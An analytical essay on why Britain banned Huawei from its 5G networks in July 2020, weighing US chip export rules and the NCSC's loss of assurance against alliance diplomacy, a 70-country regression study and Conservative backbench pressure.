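The NCSC set out the differences in its July summary. The rule had no minimum American share, so probably all of Huawei's suppliers worldwide would have to consider it. It also covered new chips made to designs HiSilicon had finished before May 2020, so Huawei was losing the chips that had helped it cope with the listing.

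The rule also obstructed Britain's inspections, apparently by accident. HCSEC, the centre that tested Huawei's equipment, was legally part of Huawei's British company, which was on the Entity List. The NCSC therefore understood that paragraph (a) of footnote 1, which covered Huawei's own work, stopped Huawei from sending HCSEC affected equipment or the designs and software files needed to analyse it. The NCSC wrote that, until this changed, the mitigation strategy was "not viable".

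The NCSC was trying to solve this by moving HCSEC into a separate company that would not be on the Entity List. This might have saved the January policy if the centre's legal status had been the only difficulty, but the NCSC then asked whether it could vouch for Huawei's equipment even if the move succeeded.

### The four courses open to Huawei

The NCSC saw four ways in which Huawei might keep supplying Britain.

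Huawei could supply equipment in breach of American export law, but the company said it would not, and the NCSC wrote that the government and industry would not accept it. The United States might also respond with a denial order, a harsher sanction it had used against ZTE. Such an order could stop Huawei from supporting equipment already in British networks.

A more realistic course was for Huawei to buy standard processors from other companies, which the May rule still allowed. The swap would be straightforward in some products but a major engineering task in others, because engineers normally choose the main chips first and design everything else around them. Fitting a different processor into a finished design is likely to introduce faults, and given Huawei's record in software, the NCSC had no confidence that the company would avoid them. Ian Levy, the NCSC's technical director, said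 on the day of the decision that products adapted in this way were "likely to suffer more security and reliability problems", as The Canary reported.

Huawei or a partner could instead try to make equipment largely without American technology. They would first have to recreate the design software and factory machines, then use these to develop new products. The NCSC called this a "truly Herculean task" that would normally take decades. If they succeeded, HCSEC would have to examine the unfamiliar tools as well as the equipment made with them. It could not recruit enough specialists to do both, and even with enough staff it might never trust the results.

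The NCSC also thought the United States was unlikely to lift or relax the rule, and it did not expect BIS to license the most important products.

Martin told the Science and Technology Committee in September 2020 that the NCSC's understanding of Huawei's supply chain had "evaporated". American chip technology had long been in use, its standards were public, and independent researchers tested it. A replacement supply chain would probably be Chinese, and he said Britain "could not possibly evaluate" the system in which it operated.

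Oliver Dowden, the minister for digital policy, told MPs on 22 July that the problem was Huawei's inability to keep relying on American patents, not where its equipment was made, according to evidence published by the UK Parliament. Nokia and Ericsson also used Chinese suppliers. Dowden described the rule loosely, since it covered American software, technology and machines, but his account was consistent with the NCSC's view that the danger lay in what Huawei would use instead.

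Greg Clark, who chaired the science committee, asked why the government had not waited to see what Huawei's new supply chain looked like. Martin answered that a new one would take time to build and the 5G roll-out could not wait. The NCSC also worried that operators were planning networks and signing contracts that would tie them to Huawei for years. They might then be unable to replace or upgrade the equipment without breaking British security rules.

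This reasoning is hard to fault given what the NCSC knew in July 2020, but it rested on more than the supply of chips. Martin said the exclusion was right because Britain could not assure the equipment "given concerns around country of origin". If Nokia had needed to redesign its base stations quickly, the NCSC would have worried about their quality too, but it would not have had to assume that a hostile state might direct the company. The chip rule changed the advice because the NCSC already distrusted Huawei and had made inspection a condition of using its equipment.

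### Expecting the rule to tighten

The NCSC also thought it "highly likely" that if Huawei found a way around the May rule, Washington would keep changing its approach until the sanction worked. If Huawei got around the rule by buying standard processors, for example, the NCSC suggested that the United States could lower the de minimis threshold to stop it.

Less than five weeks later, BIS's August rule cut off Huawei's access to standard processors, so even a successful redesign around them would have given the company only a brief reprieve. The NCSC had correctly expected tighter restrictions, though BIS used a different method from the one it had anticipated.

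The same expectation affected the NCSC's advice on equipment already in use. The May rule did not prevent Huawei from supporting this equipment, but a later sanction might, at short notice. The NCSC told the few operators that paid Huawei to help run their networks to have a plan for replacing Huawei quickly. It also recommended that Britain develop its own ability to maintain Huawei equipment.

Part of the effect came from what Britain now knew the United States was willing to do, which complicates the claim that chip denial decided the matter. At the Science and Technology Committee, an MP asked Martin whether Huawei could return if Joe Biden won the presidency and relaxed the sanctions. Martin replied that a mobile network was a programme of 20 to 30 years, and a later president could bring the sanctions back. "The power of the US legal system and sanctions system has been demonstrated,"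 he said.

Some critics thought Britain should have drawn that conclusion earlier. In his speech *Telecommunications Security Bill Second Reading*, the MP Julian Lewis called the July decision a "belated U-turn" and said the government should have anticipated the American move. Martin said in evidence that the risk of sanctions had been part of the NCSC's framework since autumn 2018. The two accounts are compatible, because the NCSC had identified the risk but still judged in January that Britain could accept it. Lewis criticised the government's handling of Huawei, but he too dated its change of course to the sanctions.

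### Assurance, not shortage

One explanation for Britain's decision to drop Huawei is that the company was about to run out of chips. Conrad Prince and James Sullivan gave roughly this explanation on the day of the decision in *The UK's New Way on Huawei*, published by the London defence think tank RUSI. They argued that the new advice was essentially about Huawei's "basic ability to function as a supplier".

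The NCSC expected shortages and estimated that the rule would affect Huawei's supply within 3 to 12 months, though it did not know how large the company's stocks were. In mid-June it wrote to the major operators recommending precautions. But it treated shortages as a separate matter, because they would slow the roll-out and leave networks with fewer suppliers without directly affecting the mitigation strategy. Huawei had also offered to set aside enough equipment and spares to meet the expected needs of two British operators for five years.

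If shortage had been the main problem, that offer would have largely solved it for those two operators. It did not help with equipment that Huawei had yet to redesign. The NCSC changed its advice because it could no longer assure the security of such equipment, and a larger supply would not have changed that. Prince and Sullivan were right that the NCSC had not revised its view of China's intentions, but they gave too much weight to supply.

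Supply was still relevant. The NCSC had always counted continuity of supply among its criteria for identifying high-risk vendors, and in July it mentioned the sanctions' likely effect on the "availability and reliability" of Huawei's products. But Huawei was already a high-risk vendor in January. In July it lost the mitigation strategy that had allowed operators to use its new equipment despite that label.

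The NCSC distinguished equipment that Huawei had adapted to comply with the May rule from equipment it had not. The strategy would still cover everything already installed and any other unadapted products, including those for 5G. It would no longer cover adapted equipment for 5G or for carrying data between parts of a network, such as microwave links. The test did not depend on when an operator bought a base station. One built to the old design with stockpiled chips could pass, but one with a substitute processor could not.

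Adapted equipment for fibre broadband was an exception. Without Huawei, Britain would have two main suppliers of mobile access equipment but only one of fibre access equipment, Nokia. The American company Adtran was about to enter the fibre market but needed time to expand. The NCSC considered relying on Nokia alone more dangerous than continuing to use Huawei. It therefore planned to concentrate HCSEC's limited capacity on fibre equipment for a short transition, but warned operators that it might be unable to approve even this equipment.

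The fibre exception is good evidence that the NCSC was not just looking for an excuse to exclude Huawei. The agency wrote that "in almost any other circumstance" it would have recommended excluding the company from new fibre equipment too. It considered removing Huawei completely from Britain's fixed and mobile networks, but concluded that this would be far riskier than leaving the equipment in place. An agency trying to please Huawei's opponents would be unlikely to volunteer that conclusion. The exception also shows that the chip rule did not settle the outcome by itself. The loss of assurance was the same for mobile and fibre, but the NCSC gave different advice for each because the number of alternative suppliers differed.

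### The decision of 14 July 2020

Prime Minister Boris Johnson chaired a National Security Council meeting on 14 July, and Dowden announced the result in the House of Commons. Operators could not buy new Huawei 5G equipment after 31 December 2020 and had to remove all Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. The UK government's press release, *Huawei to be removed from UK 5G networks by 2027* (2020), said ministers had acted "in response to new US sanctions". It also advised fibre operators to move away from buying Huawei equipment, over a period the government expected to last no more than two years.

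Dowden (2020), in *Statement on Huawei*, put the total cost of these choices at up to £2 billion and the total delay to 5G at two to three years. By this estimate, the January limits had already cost up to £1 billion and delayed 5G by a year. The ban on purchases would add up to £500 million and another year, and removal would cost hundreds of millions more.

Parallel Parliament's *UK Telecommunications* (2020) records that Dowden, when asked about Chinese investment in the debate, replied that "what has changed here are the US sanctions". When Clark suggested to him on 22 July that the new sanctions had caused the change in policy, Dowden did not disagree. He said the government could keep the policy under review but saw no prospect of Washington loosening the sanctions, whoever was president.

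Ministers may have preferred a technical explanation to a political one, so their statements alone are weak evidence. The statements are more convincing because they match the NCSC's detailed analysis and Martin's testimony, some of which he gave after leaving office. But the government went further than the NCSC advised in two respects.

The ban on purchases covered more equipment than the technical advice did. Dowden told MPs that the best way to secure the networks was to stop using new equipment "affected" by the American rule. He then announced that operators must not buy any 5G equipment from Huawei after December. The NCSC had been willing to keep covering unadapted products, which seems to include what Huawei had offered to set aside for two operators. Under the technical advice alone, those operators might have kept buying from Huawei for several years, within the 35 per cent cap.

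The order to remove equipment by 2027 had even less to do with chips. The NCSC was prepared to leave existing 5G equipment in place, and Dowden did not claim that the sanctions made removal necessary. He said MPs had sought a commitment to remove Huawei from the 5G network altogether, and he gave them a timetable. By then a revolt in the governing party had made it doubtful that Parliament would pass a telecoms security law that left Huawei in the network.

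Other things changed between January and July besides the American rule. China imposed a national security law on Hong Kong, and Britain responded by offering citizenship to nearly three million of Hong Kong's people, as Fortune (2020) reported. Dowden said the National Security Council had taken account of "wider geostrategic considerations" as well as the NCSC's advice. These events could help to explain why ministers accepted that advice so readily and added to it, though they cannot explain its content, which was about chips, tools and testing.

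The British evidence therefore supports a limited version of the claim. The May rule ended the arrangement under which Huawei could supply new 5G equipment, and there is no sign that the NCSC would have changed its advice that summer without the rule. How far this applies to other allies depends on whether they had a similar arrangement. The British government said its decision reflected "our specific national circumstances". A country that had never made its own inspections a condition of using Huawei could not lose confidence in the same way, although it might still worry about shortages or poor quality.

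### What Washington wanted

American officials mostly described the 2020 rules as a way to weaken Huawei. In its May announcement, the U.S. Department of Commerce named Huawei's chip design and manufacture abroad as the target, rather than the company's customers.

Christopher Ford, an assistant secretary of state, gave a fuller account a week later in *U.S. National Security Export Controls and Huawei* (2020). He justified the controls by accusing Huawei of stealing American technology for the Chinese state, supporting China's armed forces under a policy of "military-civil fusion", and supplying equipment for surveillance and repression. The paper is a good source on official aims because Ford's own bureau had nominated Huawei for the Entity List.

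Ford discussed the danger of relying on Huawei for 5G only in an endnote. He wrote that a country that did this would give the Chinese Communist Party the option of controlling its network or shutting it down, but he set the point aside as "not directly relevant from the perspective of U.S. export controls". This suggests that the rule's main purpose was not to change what allies bought.

Ford did hope to bring close partners round to the American view, and called it a "moral imperative" for democracies to avoid entanglement with China's high-technology authoritarianism. But he wrote of persuading them, and did not suggest that a shortage of chips would change their minds. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo came closer to connecting chip restrictions with allied choices when BIS tightened the rule in August. Lightwave's *U.S. Commerce Department closes Huawei chip ban escape hatches* quotes him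 as promising to protect "next-generation networks worldwide" and listing the export rules alongside more than a year of diplomacy about Huawei.

Some of those affected by the new sanctions saw a different purpose in them. Ben Wallace, the British defence secretary, told the Defence Sub-Committee that the United States had designed them "in a smarter way" to put more pressure on countries that used high-risk vendors. He said this was not bullying, because the United States was free to control its own technology. BusinessCloud reported that Huawei spokesman Ed Brewster blamed the British ban on "pressure from the US" and described the sanctions as an attempt to preserve America's lead in technology.

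Official papers are imperfect evidence of whether the United States meant its export controls to influence allies, because a government has little reason to announce that it is pressuring its friends. That aim also overlapped with weakening Huawei, since a Huawei that could not make reliable 5G equipment would be both weaker and less attractive as a supplier. On the written record, weakening Huawei was the main aim, and at least some American officials welcomed the effect on allies. The intent made no difference to the NCSC's assessment. When an MP suggested that Britain was being bullied, Dowden replied that the government had to deal with the consequences for Huawei's reliability, and that the intent behind the sanctions "really would not matter".

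## The case that alliances and diplomacy decided them

American diplomats had been pressing allies to exclude Huawei for more than a year before the United States restricted the company's supply of foreign chips. Some scholars and former officials think this pressure mattered more than the chip restrictions. In their view, governments that relied on the United States for their security followed its lead, and American diplomats persuaded them to act together.

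Political scientists call this a patron-client relationship. The patron protects its clients through treaties, troops and arms sales, and in return expects their support, above all against its chief rival. Keith Krach, the under secretary of state who led the American campaign in 2020, put more weight on persuasion. The Krach Institute for Tech Diplomacy's *Clean Network* recounts 60 meetings at which Krach asked foreign, finance and economic ministers about their relations with China. The ministers would call China an important trading partner, glance around, and add that they did not trust it. If this account is right, governments already distrusted China and needed the confidence to act on that distrust together.

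### Pompeo's warnings

Secretary of State Mike Pompeo warned in a speech in Budapest on 11 February 2019 that allies using Huawei equipment would find it harder to work with the United States, as Meyer (2019) reported in *U.S. Urges Allies to Shun Huawei but Faces a Rural Carrier Revolt*. Ten days later he told Fox Business that if a country put Huawei's technology in critical systems, "we won't be able to share information with them". He added that the United States might be unable to keep an embassy or a military outpost near such equipment, according to RCR Wireless News' *Pompeo*. He repeated the warning about sharing information to NATO allies in April, as TechCentral's *Pompeo warns Nato allies over Huawei* (2019) reported, and to Britain in May.

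This was a serious threat to Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which exchange intelligence with the United States in the Five Eyes alliance. Carrying it out would also have hurt the United States, whose agencies receive intelligence through the same arrangement.

The American campaign against Huawei had poor immediate results. Nextgov's *Pompeo* (2019) noted that Britain and Germany had distanced themselves from it in the same week as Pompeo's Fox interview. Robert Hannigan, a former head of GCHQ, had recently dismissed as "nonsense" the claim that Chinese technology in any part of a 5G network was an unacceptable risk. The Canadian government also thought it could manage the risk, although two US senators had warned that using Huawei might affect intelligence sharing. President Trump weakened the message further by tweeting on the day of the interview that he wanted to win "through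 competition, not by blocking out currently more advanced technologies".

Britain, perhaps the ally with the most intelligence to lose, still chose in January 2020 to cap Huawei's role in its 5G networks rather than ban the company. The threat of losing intelligence and security ties with the United States had even less force elsewhere. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's Huawei Is Winning the 5G Race* argues that it was unlikely to worry countries that were not close US partners.

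### Declarations and the Clean Network

American diplomats did better in central and eastern Europe, where they asked governments to sign bilateral declarations on 5G security. Christie, Jakobsen and Jakobsen (2023), in *The US Way or Huawei*, list agreements with Poland in September 2019, the Czech Republic in May 2020, and Slovakia and Bulgaria in October 2020. They judge that the first three effectively shut Huawei out.

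The declarations stated principles that governments still had to turn into rules for operators, so they were not bans in themselves. The passage Krach's institute quotes from the Slovak declaration is a general statement about protecting networks and citizens' privacy. Poland published its security criteria only later. But the Polish declaration is good evidence for the alliance view, because Poland looks to American forces for protection against Russia and signed eight months before BIS wrote the first chip rule against Huawei.

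The Clean Network grew out of Pompeo's announcement in April 2020 that 5G traffic entering or leaving American diplomatic buildings would have to follow a "Clean Path", free of equipment from suppliers the United States did not trust. In August he extended the programme to carriers, apps, app stores, cloud services and undersea cables. The State Department also began listing individual operators as "Clean Telcos". Light Reading's *Trump now forcing global carriers to pick a side* pointed out that this implied operators not on the list were dirty.

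By December 2020 the US government counted 53 clean countries and territories and 180 clean operators, according to ShareAmerica's *Expanded Clean Network initiative safeguards data* (2020). The Krach Institute for Tech Diplomacy's *Members of the clean network* puts the final tally at nearly 60 countries and more than 200 operators, including 26 of the 27 EU members and 27 of NATO's then 30 members.

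Krach also claims that the campaign destroyed Huawei's order book. Early in 2020 Huawei announced that it had 91 commercial 5G contracts, 47 of them in Europe. The institute says these fell to "a mere dozen" outside China. Krach had given Bloomberg a lower figure in October 2020, saying his team could count seven at most, according to the transcript in *Clean Network Results* (2020). He did not say which contracts had survived.

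### What joining meant

A country could join the Clean Network without excluding Huawei. In October 2020 Pompeo said adopting the EU's 5G toolbox was enough to join, according to the U.S. Department of State's *The Transatlantic Alliance Goes Clean* (2020). The toolbox was a set of voluntary measures the EU had drawn up to limit reliance on risky suppliers, so the United States was partly counting European policy as its own achievement.

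Many EU members were slow to use the toolbox. By June 2023 only ten of the 27 had restricted suppliers, according to European Commission figures in IEEE ComSoc's *StrandConsult Analysis* (2023). In January 2026 the Commission proposed making the measures compulsory. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the toolbox "didn't work on a voluntary basis" (De La Feld, *Critical infrastructure*, 2026).

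Outside the EU, some members' commitments were just as loose. The Dominican Republic joined in November 2020 and announced three months later that it would not exclude Huawei from 5G. Ukraine joined that December, two months after signing a cybersecurity deal with Huawei, and a Huawei 5G test took place there the following October. The Spanish operator Telefónica told Krach in 2020 that its German and Brazilian networks would soon be free of untrusted suppliers. Five years later it was still a big Huawei customer in both countries, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Omdia on resurgence of Huawei* (2025). The same article reports that Huawei was the leading supplier of radio access equipment in three of the world's five regions and third in Europe, which is hard to reconcile with a collapse to a dozen contracts.

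The Council on Foreign Relations examined every country's official policy and found that only eight, besides the United States, had banned Huawei outright. Herman and O'Brien give the same figure in *To Compete With China in 5G, America Must Solve Its Spectrum Problem*. Robert O'Brien had been Trump's national security adviser and had hailed the British ban as a sign of "growing international consensus", so he had no obvious reason to play down the campaign's results. But the passage follows the Council's wording so closely that it probably repeats the Council's count.

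Eight understates American success, and 60 overstates it. The Council also found governments that achieved much the same effect without a formal ban. France, for instance, told operators that it would not renew their licences for Huawei equipment. In another eight countries, including Belgium, Norway and Spain, the largest operators bought from Ericsson or Nokia although the governments took no public position against Huawei. American pressure may have influenced some of those purchases, but there were commercial reasons too. The telecoms analyst John Strand told Reuters that some operators avoided Chinese suppliers to reassure wary corporate customers (Euronews, 2022).

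Krach's explanations do not single out diplomacy as the cause. His institute's timeline groups three moves from the spring of 2020 as a "5G Trifecta": the Clean Path, TSMC's agreement to build a factory in Arizona, and the rule that cut Huawei off from chips. Krach led the campaign, so its leader counts chip denial among its methods. But when Bloomberg asked him why Germany seemed to be turning against Huawei, he credited NATO's need for networks it could trust, the EU toolbox and the momentum of the Clean Network, and did not mention chips. He also told reporters that events such as the pandemic, the unrest in Hong Kong and skirmishes on the Indian border were giving leaders "political will", according to Deccan Herald's *World waking up to China's true intentions to dominate 5G*.

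Krach was wrong, at least in the short run, when he said in October 2020 that Germany was about to issue rules that would in essence exclude Huawei. Two years later, Chinese suppliers accounted for 59 per cent of Germany's 5G radio access network, according to Strand Consult's *The Market for 5G RAN in Europe*.

### Seventy states compared

Christie and colleagues offer broader evidence than the campaign's own tally. They used news reports to score 70 states, roughly the top third of the world's economies, on their positions toward Huawei as of 15 October 2021. Eighteen states scored 1, meaning they were using Huawei in 5G without apparent restrictions. Another 23 scored 2 because they were open to Huawei or had left the choice to operators. A further 23 scored 3 because the government had imposed considerable restrictions or signed a 5G security agreement with the United States, or because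 major operators had chosen other suppliers. Only six scored 4, for a full ban: Australia, Britain, Japan, Poland, Romania and Sweden.

They then tested which national characteristics went with a higher score, using ordered logit, a method for outcomes that have a ranking but no measurable distance between the ranks. It assumes that every state has some underlying level of hostility to Huawei, which nobody can observe directly. Cut points divide this hidden scale into the scores. In its standard form, the model is

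$$\ln\frac{P(Y\le m)}{P(Y>m)}=\tau_m-(\beta_1X_1+\beta_2X_2+\dots)$$

where $Y$ is a state's score, $\tau_m$ is the cut point above score $m$, each $X$ is a characteristic such as the number of American troops, and each $\beta$ is the weight the model gives it. A positive weight means that more of the characteristic goes with more hostility.

Christie and colleagues ran a separate model for each of three theories. The patron-client model used three measures of dependence on the United States: whether a state was a formal ally or partner, how many American troops it hosted, and what share of its imported arms was American. All three were associated with rejecting Huawei. Troops were the strongest predictor, with a coefficient of 0.283 on the logarithm of their number. If that is the natural logarithm, a state hosting ten times as many troops has nearly double the odds of being above any given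 cut point on the outcome scale.

The table shows the study's predicted chances when one measure rises from its lowest value to its highest and the other two stay at their averages.

| Measure of dependence | Chance of unrestricted use of Huawei | Chance of a full ban |
|---|---|---|
| US troops, fewest to most | 44% to 5% | 2% to 25% |
| US share of arms imports, lowest to highest | 31% to 8% | 4% to 18% |
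| Not an ally, compared with an ally | 41% to 20% | 2% to 6% |

Another model tested whether states were responding to a threat from China. Richer states and those that spent more on their armed forces were more likely to reject Huawei, perhaps because they could better withstand Chinese retaliation. Distance from Beijing made no difference. In the trade model, states that bought a larger share of their imports from China were somewhat more accepting of Huawei, while trade with the United States had no detectable effect. Christie and colleagues conclude that the patron-client theory explains the pattern best.

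The finding deserves some weight because it covers far more countries than the handful that dominate the debate. The main American garrisons also long predate 5G networks, so a government's decision on Huawei cannot have brought them there. But even a state with the most troops had only a one in four chance of a full ban, and individual cases vary widely. Japan, Germany and South Korea, which host the largest American garrisons abroad, score 4, 3 and 2 respectively. Kuwait and Qatar, which have important American bases, both score 1. Sweden scores 4 although it was outside NATO at the time.

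### What the regression cannot show

Part of the study's link between close ties to the United States and rejection of Huawei comes from its scoring. A state could earn a 3, which counts as rejection, just by signing a 5G security agreement with the United States, and close US partners are the most likely to sign. A 3 could also reflect operators' choices instead of government policy. Norway and Vietnam both received one without any official restrictions.

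The study tests each theory in a separate model, so its estimate of the effect of troops does not control for wealth or military spending. This choice was reasonable because 70 cases cannot support many variables at once, but American troops are often stationed in rich countries, which were more likely to reject Huawei anyway. The study's results suggest that this matters. The log likelihood, a measure of fit on which values closer to zero are better, is −106.7 for the threat model and −111.4 for the patron-client model, even though the threat model had to fit two more countries. By this measure, wealth, military spending and location explain the scores better than ties to the United States do.

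A scale with four categories has three cut points, but the published results table lists five, the number for six categories. Christie and colleagues ran a six-category version as a check, so the printed weights may come from that version. They report that the two versions gave substantially the same results, so the error probably does not affect the main finding.

A bigger limitation is that the study observes each country on only one day. It can compare Poland with Kenya in October 2021, but it cannot explain why any government changed its policy. Britain hosted American forces in both January and July 2020, so their presence does not explain why its policy changed between those months. Scores could also change quickly. Christie and colleagues note that by May 2022 Canada would have risen to 4 and Turkey had arguably fallen to 1.

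The study also cannot test the effect of chip denial. The American rules restricted Huawei's suppliers everywhere at the same time, so every country in the sample faced a Huawei that had lost the same chips, and a comparison between countries can explain only their differences. If the rules had pushed all 70 governments equally towards rejection, the cut points would have shifted and the weight on troops could have stayed the same. The rules may have mattered more to a country like Britain, which relied on inspecting Huawei's products, but the study does not measure such exposure.

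The hardest problem is telling whether a host government rejected Huawei because Washington asked it to or because it had reached the same view of China itself, since the United States stations troops and sells arms where it and the host government fear the same enemies. A CSIS survey suggests that many influential people abroad shared the American view. More than two-thirds of the "thought leaders" surveyed in Asia and Europe wanted their country to ban Huawei from 5G. However, these were not the people making the decisions, and the British respondents were the least supportive of a ban in Europe.

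### Australia, Japan and South Korea

Comparing three allies separates these explanations better than the regression can. In *Decoupling from China*, Lee, Han and Zhu (2022) examined how Australia, Japan and South Korea responded to what they call the "alliance halo", the expectation that allies will support one another even on matters their treaty does not cover. All three countries depend on the United States for their defence and have China as their largest trading partner. They nevertheless responded differently, and Lee and colleagues attribute the differences to each government's own assessment of the risk from Huawei rather than to diplomatic pressure from the Trump administration.

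Australia is the clearest case. It banned Huawei from 5G in August 2018, before the United States had a ban. *Decoupling Chinese Technology and US Alliance Management*, an extract from the study that the Australian Institute of International Affairs published, says that Australia influenced Washington's view of the risks. Nextgov's report in February 2019 got the order wrong when it listed Australia among the countries "following the U.S. lead".

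Japan excluded Huawei from official contracts in December 2018 but tried to attract less attention than Australia. Lee and colleagues consider Japan's exclusion as decisive as Australia's, and argue that the two countries shared an interest in limiting China's role in regional security and future technologies. The case that Japan decided independently is weaker than the case for Australia, because the order of events does not rule out American influence and governments rarely admit to giving way to an ally.

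Lee and colleagues still attribute the decisions to security. They found that the three governments judged the danger from China as part of a broader strategy of hedging, keeping the American alliance strong while protecting their trade with China. The governments were also unsure of the United States, and during Trump's presidency they feared that it might abandon them. Australia and Japan drew closer to each other, and all three governments strengthened their cybersecurity institutions and tried to rely less on the Chinese economy. These findings count against the idea that Pompeo or Krach persuaded them, but fit a milder version of the alliance view, in which allies act alike because they see similar dangers. The findings don't support the chip explanation for Australia or Japan, since both had acted before Huawei was on the Entity List.

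South Korea had the same kind of security guarantee but feared that its ally would drag it into a quarrel with China. President Moon Jae-in's government turned down American requests to exclude Huawei, according to the Bush Center's *The Impact of U.S.-China Competition on the American Alliance System*, and left the choice to operators. SK and KT appeared on Krach's list of clean companies, while a smaller operator bought from Huawei. In October 2021, more than a year after the chip rules took full effect, Christie and colleagues reported that the South Korean government still refused to interfere.

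## The case that domestic politics decided and the rule gave the reason

Britain's ties to the United States did not change between January and July 2020, but Washington issued the chip rule, and a revolt grew among Conservative MPs who wanted Huawei out of 5G altogether. On this third view, Boris Johnson's government gave way to political pressure at home and from Washington, and used the rule as its public, technical reason.

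Krolikowski and Hall (2023), in *Non-decision decisions in the Huawei 5G dilemma*, call the British ban a "non-decision decision", meaning one that avoids an explicit, definitive or single choice of one policy over the others. In their account, Japan never announced its choice, Germany divided its choice into small steps that attracted less notice, and Britain denied making a choice by presenting the ban as the inevitable result of an American rule it did not control.

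In this account, governments cited the rule because they feared punishment. A country that trades heavily with China and relies on the United States for security risks angering one of them whatever it decides about Huawei. Other governments knew that Chinese imports of Australian goods had been cut after Australia openly banned the company. A government that can blame US law for excluding Huawei gives Beijing less reason to retaliate.

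Krolikowski and Hall chose their three countries to develop and illustrate the concept, not to test what caused the bans. They picked governments that had, in their reading, each avoided an open decision in a different way. They also regard the three as hard cases, because Japan, Germany and Britain had the world's third, fourth and fifth largest economies and their own intelligence services, and so should have withstood outside pressure better than most. None had a company that could replace Huawei's full range of 5G equipment, which makes protectionism an unlikely motive. But because all three cases fit the pattern, comparing them cannot show how common it is. Nor can it show whether politics caused the British ban, which has to be judged on the British evidence alone.

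### The Conservative revolt

In March 2020, 38 Conservative MPs backed an amendment to exclude Huawei from 5G by 2023. The amendment failed, but Johnson's majority was 80, so about 40 defections could defeat the government if every opposition party voted against it.

The rebels disputed the reasoning behind the January cap on grounds that did not depend on Huawei's access to chips. They argued that the line between a network's core and its edge would not hold in practice, and that even a limited role would tie operators to Huawei for years. They also rejected the NCSC's case for keeping a third supplier. Huawei had long undercut its competitors, probably with state support, so they thought its presence would eventually leave fewer suppliers.

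During the spring, MPs with other complaints about China joined them. Some were angry about how Beijing had handled the coronavirus outbreak, which had also exposed Britain's reliance on China for essential goods. Others objected to Beijing's plan to impose a national security law on Hong Kong. According to Krolikowski and Hall, the rebels and their supporters numbered 50 by May, enough to defeat the government.

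Johnson could not wait for the revolt to fade, because the January limits were guidance and ministers wanted to make them law. Dowden acknowledged in the Commons debate of 14 July that he had promised in March to introduce a telecoms security bill before Parliament's summer break. The bill would have given the rebels another chance to vote to exclude Huawei.

The figure of 50 is less reliable than the 38, because it is an estimate of support rather than a count of votes, and Krolikowski and Hall take it from a single press report. That report also described plans Johnson's office was making in response to the chip rule, so it must have appeared after 15 May, and the rule itself may have encouraged some of the wavering MPs. Still, contemporaries took the revolt seriously. Meyer (2020), in *The U.K. is finally banning Huawei’s 5G equipment*, wrote on the day of the ban that the government had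 given in both to the United States and to many of its own MPs.

### What officials told Huawei in private

On 2 June 2020, between the rule and the ban, Johnson's aide Edward Lister held a video call with Huawei executives and their lobbyist, Guto Harri. The minutes leaked in February 2022, just after Johnson hired Harri as his communications director. Harri had asked which ministers could receive a "nudge" on Huawei's behalf, according to ITV News' *New Number 10 communications chief lobbied Downing Street for Huawei, leak suggests* (2022).

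Lister told them, "We are caught." The government wanted Huawei's technology, but there was "an American concern and a parliamentary concern". He said many MPs in different parties had a problem with China, some because they put the American alliance first and others because they were angry about Covid, Hong Kong or human rights. Jersey Evening Post's *No 10 insists Guto Harri’s Huawei lobbying was within rules* reported that the minutes also suggest Johnson did not want to ban Huawei. The Independent's *New No 10 comms director lobbied Johnson’s chief of staff for Huawei* reported that Downing Street confirmed the meeting.

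This is good evidence that Johnson's office saw Huawei as a political problem while the NCSC was still working on its review. Lister did not mention chips or the testing centre in the passages that Krolikowski and Hall quote. But he was speaking to a company that his government might be about to ban, and had good reason to blame Parliament and the Americans. His "American concern" could also have included the new rule.

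The order of events in May fits poorly with the official account, in which the technical advice came before the policy. CSIS's *The United Kingdom's Policy U-Turn on Huawei* dates the reversal to a week after the rule, when the NCSC had barely begun its reassessment. Press reports at the time said Johnson's office was planning a complete ban. But on 26 May the headline of Meyer (2020), *The U.K. may soon change its mind about Huawei*, still treated the change as a possibility, and a week later Lister described a dilemma. Johnson's office seems to have prepared for a ban before it had the advice, but without having decided on one.

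Officials were apparently more candid with Huawei in July. The Observer, a British Sunday newspaper, reported that they had told the company the ban was partly "geopolitical" and followed heavy pressure from President Trump. They also reportedly gave Huawei the impression that Britain might revisit the decision if Trump lost the November election and Washington softened. Taipei Times (2020) reprinted the story, in which Kevan Jones, a Labour member of Parliament's intelligence committee, also called the decision geopolitical. Huawei refused to discuss the talks, and the government repeated that it had acted on the NCSC's analysis.

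Bloomberg's *U.K. Told Huawei That U.S. Pressure Contributed to Ban* noted that the Observer did not say how it had obtained this information. Even if the story is accurate, officials may have been trying to make the ban easier for Huawei to accept, because Britain needed the company to keep supporting its existing networks and paying for the testing centre in Banbury. The hint about a change of president is also hard to reconcile with Dowden's evidence to MPs a few days later, when he said he expected no loosening of the sanctions whoever won. The "geopolitical" reason in the story is American pressure, not the Conservative revolt, so it supports the alliance view at least as much as the domestic one.

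In public, ministers conceded only a little. Matt Hancock, the health secretary, said the ban resulted from a technical assessment, but added that Britain wanted a good trade deal with the United States and that this was "a very important consideration", The New European reported. Dowden told the Science and Technology Committee that the sanctions were the "principal and overriding consideration", though he expected the National Security Council to be mindful of wider geopolitics. Vince Cable, a former business secretary, later said more bluntly that Britain banned Huawei "because the Americans told us we should do it", according to the Chinese state newspaper China Daily. Cable had left government in 2015, so his remark is weak evidence of what ministers discussed in 2020.

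### The gap between the advice and the removal order

Politics explains the removal of Huawei's equipment much better than it explains the ban on buying more. The NCSC objected to equipment that Huawei would have to redesign, which was no reason to remove what was already installed. 5Gradar's *Special Huawei report* reproduces guidance that operators could keep using the installed equipment and should buy enough spares for its expected lifetime.

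| Huawei equipment | NCSC advice, July 2020 | Ministers' decision, July 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| New 5G equipment redesigned because of the rule | Do not use | Do not buy after 31 December 2020 |
| New 5G equipment unaffected by the rule | May use, within the January limits | Do not buy after 31 December 2020 |
| 5G equipment already installed | Keep, within the January limits | Remove by the end of 2027 |
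| 4G, 3G and fibre access equipment already installed | Keep | No removal date |

The NCSC had also advised against stripping Huawei out of all Britain's networks, because the risks "far outweighed" those of keeping the equipment.

Krolikowski and Hall miss this gap, although it is some of the best evidence for their argument. The NCSC was willing to go on covering unadapted 5G equipment, including equipment that operators were about to install. Krolikowski and Hall write instead that it recommended installing no Huawei equipment once the rule took effect, and that this amounted to a comprehensive ban. Ministers therefore decided more for themselves than the two scholars recognize.

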